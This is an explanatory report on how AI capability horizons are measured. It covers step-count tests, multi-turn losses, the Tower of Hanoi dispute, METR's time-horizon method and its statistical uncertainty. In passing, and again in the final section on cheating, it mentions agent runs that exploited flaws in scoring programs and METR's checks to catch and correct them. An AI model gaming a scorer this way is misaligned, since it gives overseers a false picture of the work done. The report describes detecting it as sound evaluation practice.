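Qwen3-32B did worse when it received few words per turn and so needed many turns. It also used more tokens in total, although each turn was easy. Sinha and colleagues think it was overthinking, or spending a lot of reasoning on questions that don't need it.

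Gemma3 12B did best with very few or very many words per turn and failed badly in between. Sinha and colleagues conclude that it has trouble when there are many turns and each is also fairly complex. Some of the failures in the middle could be due to a lack of context space, since the model used more tokens there than at the extremes and filled its context window in the experiment with ten words per turn. This explanation is a guess from two experiments, and a run with a larger context window would test it.

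No single number of words per turn was best for both models. A test that fixes the number therefore favours some models over others, and a model's single-turn horizon is a poor guide to how it will do when the same work is split across several turns. Neither model has a published single-turn step count in the hundreds, as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 do, so the experiment doesn't show how those two would respond.

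In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues found a more consistent disadvantage to spreading a task over several messages, but on a different kind of task. They split complete instructions for tasks such as writing a function or a database query into fragments and revealed one fragment per message. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. Models that received all the fragments in one message did nearly as well as with the original instruction, so the loss came from spreading the information over the conversation and had little to do with the wording of the fragments.

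In 2026, Laban and colleagues found that recent models still lose up to 33% when a task is spread over several messages. The largest loss is now smaller than the earlier average, which suggests some progress if the tests are comparable.

These models often answered before they had all the information, filled the gaps with assumptions and kept those assumptions after later messages contradicted them. This resembles self-conditioning, since an earlier reply makes a later one worse. But in the word sum, the first message explains the entire task, and the model always has enough information to work out the right answer for the current turn. Laban and colleagues measured how well models revise their work as the requirements become clear. Chatbots and coding agents often need that ability, but a step horizon doesn't measure it.

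### Access to code

A model that may run code can make the word sum almost trivial. If the dictionary is stored as `values` and the list as `words`, the whole task is

```python
sum(values[w] for w in words)
```

and the computer carries out every lookup and addition. If the list is in a file, the model writes the same short program for 50 words as for 50,000, so the test no longer has a meaningful horizon. If the list is only in the message, the model must first copy all the words into its program. It could still leave one out, and a long enough list would exceed the output cap. The horizon would then measure how reliably the model copies text.

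Guo and colleagues recommend handing exact computations to a tool after about 20 steps. The right threshold varies by task, but the advice makes sense. For example, a tool is a better choice for summing 2,000 numbers than a model working in prose.

Sinha and colleagues defend testing models without tools by arguing that much reasoning is too fuzzy to turn into a program, so a model has to carry out some steps itself. For instance, an agent that compares 40 job applications can't leave the judgements to a short script. Sinha and colleagues add that calling the right tools in the right order also takes reliable execution. Both points are fair, but they don't show that how many sums a model can do predicts how many applications it can compare or how many tool calls it can make.

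### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the summer of 2025, researchers argued over what it means when a model fails at a long puzzle. The main issues were output limits, the form of the answer and access to code. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, started the argument in June. It tested thinking models and their non-thinking counterparts on four puzzles that could be made steadily larger. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the model had to write out every move, with a cap of 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked the list.

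The non-thinking models did at least as well as the thinking models on the smallest puzzles. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds of model failed completely on the largest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but failed with ten, which take 1,023. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted these results as a limit on the models' ability to reason.

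In one Tower of Hanoi experiment, the prompt included the solution algorithm, so the models only had to follow it. They still failed at about the same number of disks. This design is very close to that of the word sum, which also gives the model the plan. The result is good evidence of a problem with execution but weaker evidence about reasoning, because a model that can't follow a known procedure for 1,023 moves would fail whether or not it could have discovered the procedure.

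The sudden collapse also seems less surprising when plotted against moves, because each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would solve the five-disk puzzle (31 moves) 73% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle (255 moves) 8% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle (1,023 moves) almost never. Plotted against the number of disks, these results would look like a sudden loss of ability.

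The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, appeared within days. Its author, Alex Lawsen, had written it with Anthropic's model Claude Opus. It made three objections:

- The full list of moves for a large Tower of Hanoi doesn't fit within the output cap. Some models said as much and stopped on purpose.
- Some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. In these puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. With a boat for three, there is no solution for six pairs or more, yet the models scored zero for not finding one.
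- When asked for a program that prints the moves, several models gave a correct answer for 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves, in under 5,000 tokens.

The second objection is right, and it makes the scores on those puzzles worthless. The first is right only for the largest towers. At roughly ten tokens per move, eight disks need about 2,600 tokens and ten disks about 10,000, both far below the 64,000-token cap. The cap becomes a problem at about 12 or 13 disks, or slightly earlier if the model drafts the whole list of moves in its reasoning first. Lawsen's estimate of the tokens needed was much too high because it grew with the square of the number of moves. Lawsen later wrote in the post *When Your Joke Paper Goes Viral* that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes.

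Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, made the same point about eight disks in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. He was also unimpressed by the programs, since code for the Tower of Hanoi is easy to find online and models may have memorised it. The objection has some force, because the puzzle is a standard exercise for programming students. A correct program shows that the model knows the procedure and can write it as code, but not that it worked the procedure out or could carry out 32,767 moves itself.

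In another reply, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan argued that the Apple researchers had measured what models can do when confined to text. They reported that a model whose text-only answer was that a puzzle was impossible could solve that puzzle, and much larger versions of it, once it had tools. This result is more relevant to someone deciding whether to use an agent, but it doesn't show how many steps the model can execute without help, because the computer carries out the moves.

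In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran two of the puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They had models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time and had two models work on it together, which made the output cap much less of an obstacle. The models still had trouble at around eight disks. This supports Shojaee and colleagues' main factual claim, that the cap alone did not cause the failures.

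The rerun had the opposite result on the river crossing. When the researchers used only puzzles with a solution, models solved ones with more than 100 pairs. These need a boat that holds at least four people, which allows a simple method in which one pair ferries the others across, one pair at a time. For 100 pairs, that takes 197 crossings. In the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed on a puzzle with three pairs and a boat for two, which takes only 11 crossings. A long solution that repeats one pattern can thus be easier for a model than a short one that requires finding the right order of moves, so the number of steps alone isn't enough to judge how hard a puzzle is.

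Splitting up the Tower of Hanoi did not help much in the rerun. A few months later, however, Meyerson and colleagues got a non-thinking model through 20 disks by supplying a strategy and taking a vote on every move. The difficulty at eight disks therefore came from the particular models and how they were used, and a system built around a weaker model could solve larger puzzles.

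## How is task length measured in human working time?

METR's tests don't give the model a plan, but they let it run code, look things up and take many turns, which the word sum does not allow. Such tasks have no natural unit to count, so METR measures their length by the time skilled people need to do them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by collecting tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For the first version of the measure, Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, all of which a program can score. Sixty-six are single actions that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Ninety-seven come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. The other seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, and they rate each at eight hours. For example, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes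 about a minute, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, because the person must first infer the conversion rules from examples.

METR times professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. It gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which a single slow attempt influences less than it would the ordinary average. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human times.

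People succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks, which come from HCAST and RE-Bench. Leaving out the failed attempts could make hard tasks look shorter than they are, if the people who gave up would have needed the longest. But METR expects its times to be too long overall, because its testers know much less about a task than professionals know about their everyday work.

METR then tries the model on a small separate set of tasks to choose a suitable scaffold. It runs the model six times on each task in the main set, with limits on tokens and time. (Kwa and colleagues used eight runs.) METR counts each run as a success or a failure, even when the task has a graded score. On RE-Bench, for example, a model succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring program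 instead of doing the work, and correct those scores.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a set of about 230 tasks, grouped into about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks. To keep large families from dominating the results, Kwa and colleagues weight each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

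Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, the one that researchers later used for GPT-6 Astra's answers without written reasoning:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is again the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. The curve depends on the ratio of t to h, so going from 15 minutes to an hour counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from 4 hours to 16. This is an assumption, and Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes.

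### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 50 tasks, ten at each of five lengths, and runs a model six times on each task. The table gives invented results, with all tasks weighted equally.

| Human time | Successes in 60 runs | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 56 | 93% | 93% |
| 15 minutes | 47 | 78% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 33 | 55% | 54% |
| 4 hours | 15 | 25% | 25% |
| 16 hours | 5 | 8% | 9% |

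Logistic regression finds the values of h and β that make these successes and failures most probable, which are about 70 minutes and 0.90. The 50% horizon is therefore 70 minutes, although none of the tasks was that long. To find the 80% horizon, the tester sets P(t) to 0.8 and solves for t:

$$t = h \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta} = 70 \times 0.214 \approx 15 \text{ minutes}$$

The 80% horizon is a little over a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

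A smooth curve can hide large differences between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success on a particular two-hour task would rarely be 50%. Repeating a failed attempt would help on some of these tasks and waste money on others.

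### From two seconds to twelve hours

METR first published the method in March 2025. Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon of GPT-2, from 2019, at two seconds and that of OpenAI's o3, from 2025, at 110 minutes. Over that period, the horizon of the leading models doubled every 207 days, or about seven months. Kwa and colleagues trust this rate more than any one model's horizon. If the suite contains tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the rate of growth changes much less.

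In January 2026, METR replaced its task set with a suite of 228 tasks, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. The new suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. The human data was therefore weakest for the long tasks, which matter most for measuring the strongest models.

The new tasks raised the results for newer models and lowered them for older ones. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, so the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR had not retested the earliest models and reused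 their old figures in the new calculation.

The new suite was soon too easy as well. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 then came out with a horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and the human times for those were often guesses. In May, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

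### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results on abilities that could speed up AI research, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, the update adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones.

The leading models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information, a technology news outlet, for this figure and names GPT-6 Astra as one of the models. A working week is about 40 hours, and Cotra had given models only a 20% chance of exceeding that length by the end of 2026. Faisal also reports that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, which are hard to avoid because timing several experts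 on a single week-long task would take weeks of skilled labour. A one-week horizon therefore depends largely on someone's judgement of how long the work would take.

The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to the same report. News coverage compares this with the original chart's doubling time of four months. Four months is close to the rate since 2023 in Time Horizon 1.1, while the better-known figure of seven months covers the years since 2019. METR had also calculated a doubling time of 89 days, or about three months, for the period since 2024. The new figure confirms that growth has been faster than the long-run trend, but it isn't evidence that growth accelerated further in 2026.

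Kwa and colleagues calculated that if the horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would pass one month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Getting there from 40 hours takes about two more doublings, which would take seven or eight months at the recent rate.

The models did worse on work that calls for judgment. In one task, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR's staff scored. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. They rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar", so a design could apparently meet the bar without being useful. In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

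These results are difficult to express as a time horizon because the curve requires many tasks, each with a human time and a clear pass or fail, and the new suite has only a few judgment tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. In earlier METR research, Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those that lacked clear feedback or required them to seek out information, than on tidier tasks of the same length. Scores on both kinds of task rose at similar rates over time.

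### Different people and different fields

The length of a task depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave AI agents, outside contractors and METR's own programmers some real repair jobs from METR's software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained the code. A repair that takes a maintainer ten minutes could therefore take a contractor between 50 minutes and three hours. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. METR accordingly describes a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours.

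METR compared several fields of work and found that horizons grew exponentially in a similar way but differed greatly in length. In July 2025, its estimates for operating a computer by clicking and typing on the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and mathematics. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. With a range that wide, a model with an eight-hour horizon in one field could have a horizon of a few minutes in another.

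Even within software, the growth rate depends on the tasks. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to public software projects. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks over a similar period. They suspect the difference is partly due to the benchmark's human times, which represent how long a maintainer would need and may understate the length of the easier repairs in particular.

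### Why steps don't convert into hours

If a person needs four seconds to look up a word and add its value, 2,176 words take about 145 minutes. This is close to GPT-5's original 50% time horizon of 138 minutes, but the match is a coincidence, as the next two models show. The table uses METR's older time horizons because they cover all three models.

| Model | Steps in one turn (80% success) | Time horizon (50% success) | Seconds per step that would make them equal |
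|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 138 minutes | 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 75 minutes | 10.4 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 109 minutes | 17.0 |

If steps converted to human working time at a fixed rate, the last column would have the same number in every row. The two measures use different success rates, but this would change all three numbers by the same factor if the models' success rates fell equally steeply as tasks got longer. GPT-5 has five times the step horizon of Claude Sonnet 4 but less than twice its time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 also rank in opposite order on the two measures, though their estimates are too uncertain for this to mean much.

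A person making one move every two seconds would need about 583 hours, or three and a half months of full-time work, to complete the million-move Tower of Hanoi. GPT-4.1 mini made all those moves correctly within Meyerson and colleagues' system, but this doesn't show that it can do a programming project that takes a person three and a half months.

One reason for the mismatch is that the two kinds of test require different skills. In the single-turn word sum, the model receives the plan and must finish in one reply without tools. In a METR task, the agent decides what to do, runs commands, reads the results and tries another approach when something fails. Its model may produce hundreds of replies along the way, and it can hand long calculations to a program, so a weakness at addition without tools may not matter.

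The other reason is METR's rule that work people could easily divide among themselves, such as a thousand one-hour problems, doesn't count as one long task. The rule also excludes searching a ten-million-word text for particular facts.

The word sum fails this test badly, because a hundred people could split the 2,176 words and finish their shares in about a minute and a half. By METR's standard, the sum is a four-second task done 2,176 times, with some addition at the end. Asking for every running total would change little, since each person could add the total of the earlier shares to their own figures. Sending one word per turn forces the model to work in order, but only because the tester holds back the rest of the list.

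Some other step tests do better because extra people wouldn't save time. In a Turing machine simulation, for example, nobody can start the second half without knowing what the tape looks like after the first. Still, one person could stop at any transition and pass the rules, the state and the tape to a stranger, who could continue without knowing anything else. METR's typical long task, debugging a complex system, would be harder to hand over because much of the time goes into learning about the problem. A test that gives the model all the rules at the start requires no comparable learning.

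### Where the two measures agree

On both measures, models fail more often as tasks get longer. Across the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests an explanation much like that of Sinha and colleagues, which is that agents often have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

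Thinking models also last longer on both the word sum and the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. On the Time Horizon tasks, GPT-4o had a 50% horizon of about five minutes, while o3, a thinking model from the same company, had one of about two hours. OpenAI released them about a year apart, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. The word sum provides better evidence of reasoning's effect, because Sinha and colleagues could switch written reasoning on and off in the same model.

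The failures of METR's agents show how much a step horizon leaves out. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's first thinking model, and sorted them by cause:

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
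| Other | 1 | 1 |

Mistakes in mental arithmetic or reasoning, the category closest to what the word sum tests, caused only about a fifth of each model's failures. The largest change was in failures from repeated actions, which fell from 12 to 2. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, but o1 solved more of the easy tasks, so its failures were on harder ones. A model could therefore add up thousands of words without a mistake and still abandon a repair job after the first obstacle.

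A time horizon combines planning, knowledge, persistence and execution in one number, so a short horizon doesn't show which of them needs work. A model with a long horizon may still execute unreliably without help, because an agent that loses track of a running total can write a program to keep it. Someone who needs a model to compare 40 job applications in a single reply would have to test that directly.

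## When can two models be ranked by their horizons?

In the single-turn word sum, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Grok 4 reached 384. Sinha and colleagues used only 20 to 50 rollouts for models this capable, so luck could explain some of the gaps.

### Twenty rollouts or fifty

Suppose a model gets 16 of 20 sums right on lists of K words, which is exactly the required 80%. Its true accuracy at that length could easily be higher or lower. The 95% confidence interval, the usual range for this kind of uncertainty, runs from about 58% to 92%. If step accuracy is constant and the true accuracy at K words is A, the true 80% horizon is

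$$H_{0.8} = K \times \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln A}$$

With 20 rollouts, this puts the horizon between 0.41 and 2.65 times K. With 40 correct sums out of 50, the range narrows to 0.56 to 1.87 times K. The table applies these factors to the published step counts as an illustration.

| Model | Reported steps | Range with 20 rollouts | Range with 50 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 900 to 5,770 | 1,210 to 4,070 |
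| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 180 to 1,150 | 240 to 810 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 160 to 1,020 | 210 to 720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 50 to 320 | 67 to 225 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 can't be ranked on this evidence. Under the same assumptions, a tester would need about 2,800 rollouts per model to tell horizons of 432 and 384 apart.

GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 is clear with 50 rollouts, where the ranges for their horizons are far apart. With 20 rollouts the ranges overlap slightly, but for the two models to be equal, GPT-5 would have to have been very lucky and Claude Sonnet 4 very unlucky. Calculating the ratio of GPT-5's horizon to Claude Sonnet 4's directly gives a range of about 1.4 to 19 with 20 rollouts and 2.1 to 12 with 50. GPT-5 is probably ahead in either case, but the estimate that it can carry out five times as many steps is rough.

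The real uncertainty could be smaller or larger than this. It would be smaller if accuracy falls steeply with length, as Hou and colleagues found on other tasks, because a given error in accuracy would then correspond to a smaller error in length. On the steep curve used as an example earlier, lengthening a task by one step raises the error rate at all of its steps by 1%. If only the basic error rate β₀ of that curve is uncertain, a score of 16 out of 20 at 230 steps would put the horizon between about 171 and 301 steps, or 0.74 to 1.3 times the reported value. The uncertainty could be larger because the binary search makes a decision at every length it tries, and one unlucky failure early on permanently excludes all longer lists. The model's score at the reported length also need not be exactly 80%.

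Sinha and colleagues gave every model the same lists, which should help a comparison because an unusually hard list is hard for every model. But the search tests models at different lengths, so they rarely attempt the same sums. A tester who only wants to rank two models could choose one length and compare them list by list. Suppose that on 20 lists of 1,000 words, both models are right on eight, only the first is right on nine, only the second is right on one, and both fail on two. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur only about 2% of the time. Twenty lists can be enough to rank two models, though far too few to measure either model's horizon.

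### The uncertainty of a time horizon

METR runs a model at least six times on each of its tasks, for a total of more than a thousand runs. These give less information than the same number of independent runs would. Under METR's fitted curve, if a model's runs on the same task were independent, they would all succeed or all fail for about 60% of model-task pairs. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened for 83%. Repeating tasks therefore adds little information, and the precision of a time horizon depends mainly on the number of different tasks near the model's limit.

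METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra counted 19 tasks in the suite that should take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. With so few failures among the longest tasks, the data hardly limit how long the model's horizon could be.

The analyst's choices also matter more when a model's horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes a mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026. The fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, which made all the fitted curves too shallow. Removing the penalty shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The penalty had also tended to make the 50% horizons of weak models too short, so it had exaggerated the gap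 between old and new models. The figure of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

METR then tried other defensible ways of analysing the same runs. The table gives some of the results for Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard analysis | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Every run on tasks under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 hours |
| Adjusted for random error in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
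| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for random error | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The shape of the logistic curve explains why, in the second row, a better record on short tasks gives a shorter 50% horizon. The curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls while the 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours.

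The adjustment for random error reflects how uncertain the human times are. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded times are likely too high by chance, which lengthens the horizons of the strongest models. METR is very uncertain about the size of this adjustment and can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

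Leaving out the public tasks changed the horizon by only 5 to 10% for most models but by 40% for Opus 4.6, largely because of four machine learning problems from RE-Bench. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in 0 to 50% of its attempts at each problem, and Opus 4.6 in 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours. The horizon of Opus 4.6 is 2.4 times as long with the public tasks and about 1.4 times as long without them, so these four problems account for much of the gap between the two models.

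None of these analyses puts Opus 4.6 behind Opus 4.5's published figure, and all stay within the wide interval. That interval isn't the right one for ranking the models, because METR calculates it separately for each model by repeatedly drawing new samples of task families, tasks and attempts. The two models attempted the same tasks, so a sample with many easy tasks lengthens both horizons. An analyst could compare them by drawing one sample of tasks at a time, estimating both horizons from it and counting how often each model comes out ahead. One model can be ahead in nearly every sample even when the two intervals overlap a great deal.

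### Models near the end of the suite

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite at the time. That suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours. If it gave two models estimates of 20 and 40 hours, the difference would come mostly from the assumed shape of the curve. Tests of GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning had the same problem when researchers added ten invented benchmarks.

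In November, Kinniment and colleagues published results that include much longer tasks, which should raise the limit. But Cotra wonders whether human working time is still a good unit for tasks that long. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide among several people, but a project that takes one person a month is usually easy to split, and may even go better with a written plan and separate assignments. The month-long project may therefore be mostly a bundle of shorter tasks. If all long projects could be split this way, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, and longer tasks would no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. A colleague at METR has proposed measuring tasks by how long they would take a large team.

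METR's chart also doesn't cover every model. METR says on its results page that it has limited capacity, and in August 2026 the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. The chart may therefore be missing a model stronger than the one at the top.

### Rankings that depend on the success rate

The ranking of two models can depend on the required success rate. Suppose model A has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a shallow curve (β = 0.5), and model B has a 50% horizon of 5 hours and a steeper curve (β = 0.9). The 80% horizon is the 50% horizon times (1/4)^(1/β), which is 30 minutes for A and 64 minutes for B, so B ranks higher at 80%. The curves cross at tasks of about 2.8 hours, where both models succeed about 63% of the time. B is the better choice for shorter tasks and A for longer ones.

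Such a crossing may be real or may come from the fit. The curve has only two parameters, so its two ends can't move independently. In its note on the limits of time horizons, METR points out that if a model improves on the long tasks it solves about 20% of the time, its 80% horizon can get shorter even though it got no worse at short tasks. A higher 80% horizon is therefore weak evidence that a model is more reliable on short tasks, unless its actual success rates on those tasks are also higher.

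One way to avoid this is to give every model the same steepness, so that the curves never cross and the order is the same at every success rate. Of the versions METR compared, this one best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Estimating a separate steepness for each model seems to add more noise than information.

Switching between reasonable curves may change the distances between models' horizons more than their order. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted METR's curve and a constant-failure-rate curve to results on a collection of mathematical programming problems. The two curves gave very similar rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark because they depend on which people set the human times, which problems are included and which attempts exist for each model.

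### Two reanalyses of METR's data

METR's chart uses a logarithmic scale, on which a tenfold increase always covers the same distance. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian used METR's 228 tasks and 26 models to test whether a tenfold increase also always represents the same amount of progress. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others but never falls.

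Nguyen and Fithian built two versions. The simpler one changes only the relationship between time and difficulty. The other uses item-response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. This version lets two tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and it allows for similarities between related tasks and between repeated runs. Both versions predicted results on unseen task families better than a logistic curve with shared steepness on all 12 measures used, though some of the differences were small compared with their uncertainty.

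The spline is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model with a 15-minute horizon is ahead of one with a 4-minute horizon, but by less than it appears on the chart.

The new estimates differ most for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the three methods give nearly the same estimates. However, longer tasks could contain another flat stretch, which extending the existing line would not reveal.

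*BRIDGE* (2026) also applies item-response theory, using METR data, and reports that a straight line relating estimated difficulty to the logarithm of human time explains 81% of the variation. This result is compatible with the previous one, although it sounds different. METR's tasks range from about a second to 30 hours, and a straight line can fit that whole range well while missing a flat section in the middle.

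The other reanalysis concerns the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post from November, examined what happens when these times are treated as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable:

- Including the uncertainty of the human times widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%.
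- Taking account of people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47%.
- If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 either way.

The factor of 2.3 is hypothetical, and nobody has found an error of that size. Correcting for the failed attempts would also lengthen horizons, while METR's adjustment for random error shortens them for the strongest models, so the two corrections would partly cancel.

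If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon changes by that factor and the ranking stays the same. For example, if each task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, horizons of 2 and 4 hours become 4 and 8. This matters when judging whether a model can do a day's work, but not when choosing between two models. An error that grows with task length is a bigger problem. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short. This could change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check it.

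The past trend is also much more certain than any forecast made from it. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, another LessWrong post, fits four models of progress to METR's data about equally well. The four models give similar past trends but very different forecasts.

### Scaffolds, providers and cheating

A horizon describes a model in a particular set-up. METR chooses a scaffold for each model separately, from general-purpose scaffolds and the developers' own products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

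METR measured part of this effect when it moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). METR compared five models on the original tasks in both systems.

| Model | 50% horizon in Vivaria | 50% horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
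| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between their horizons differ. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is 1.3 times o3's in Vivaria and 2.1 times in Inspect. Random variation between runs explains some of this, though GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria when METR compared scores task by task. METR thinks Vivaria's scaffold or prompts suited them slightly better. On the newer, larger suite, the three models that METR ran in both systems had almost the same horizons in each. A change of system like this should not reorder models whose horizons differ by a factor of five, but it might reorder models whose horizons differ by 20%.

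The provider matters for models whose weights anyone can download, because many companies run the same model on their own hardware with their own settings, and a fault at the provider would look like a weakness of the model. METR looks for a provider that runs the model correctly and stably and doesn't keep METR's private tasks.

Cheating can distort a comparison more than one would expect from how often it happens. METR uses keyword searches, language models and manual checks to find runs that exploited a flaw in the scoring program. Several people then review the suspicious runs before METR changes any scores. When METR revised its task suite, it changed or removed some tasks that were easy to exploit.

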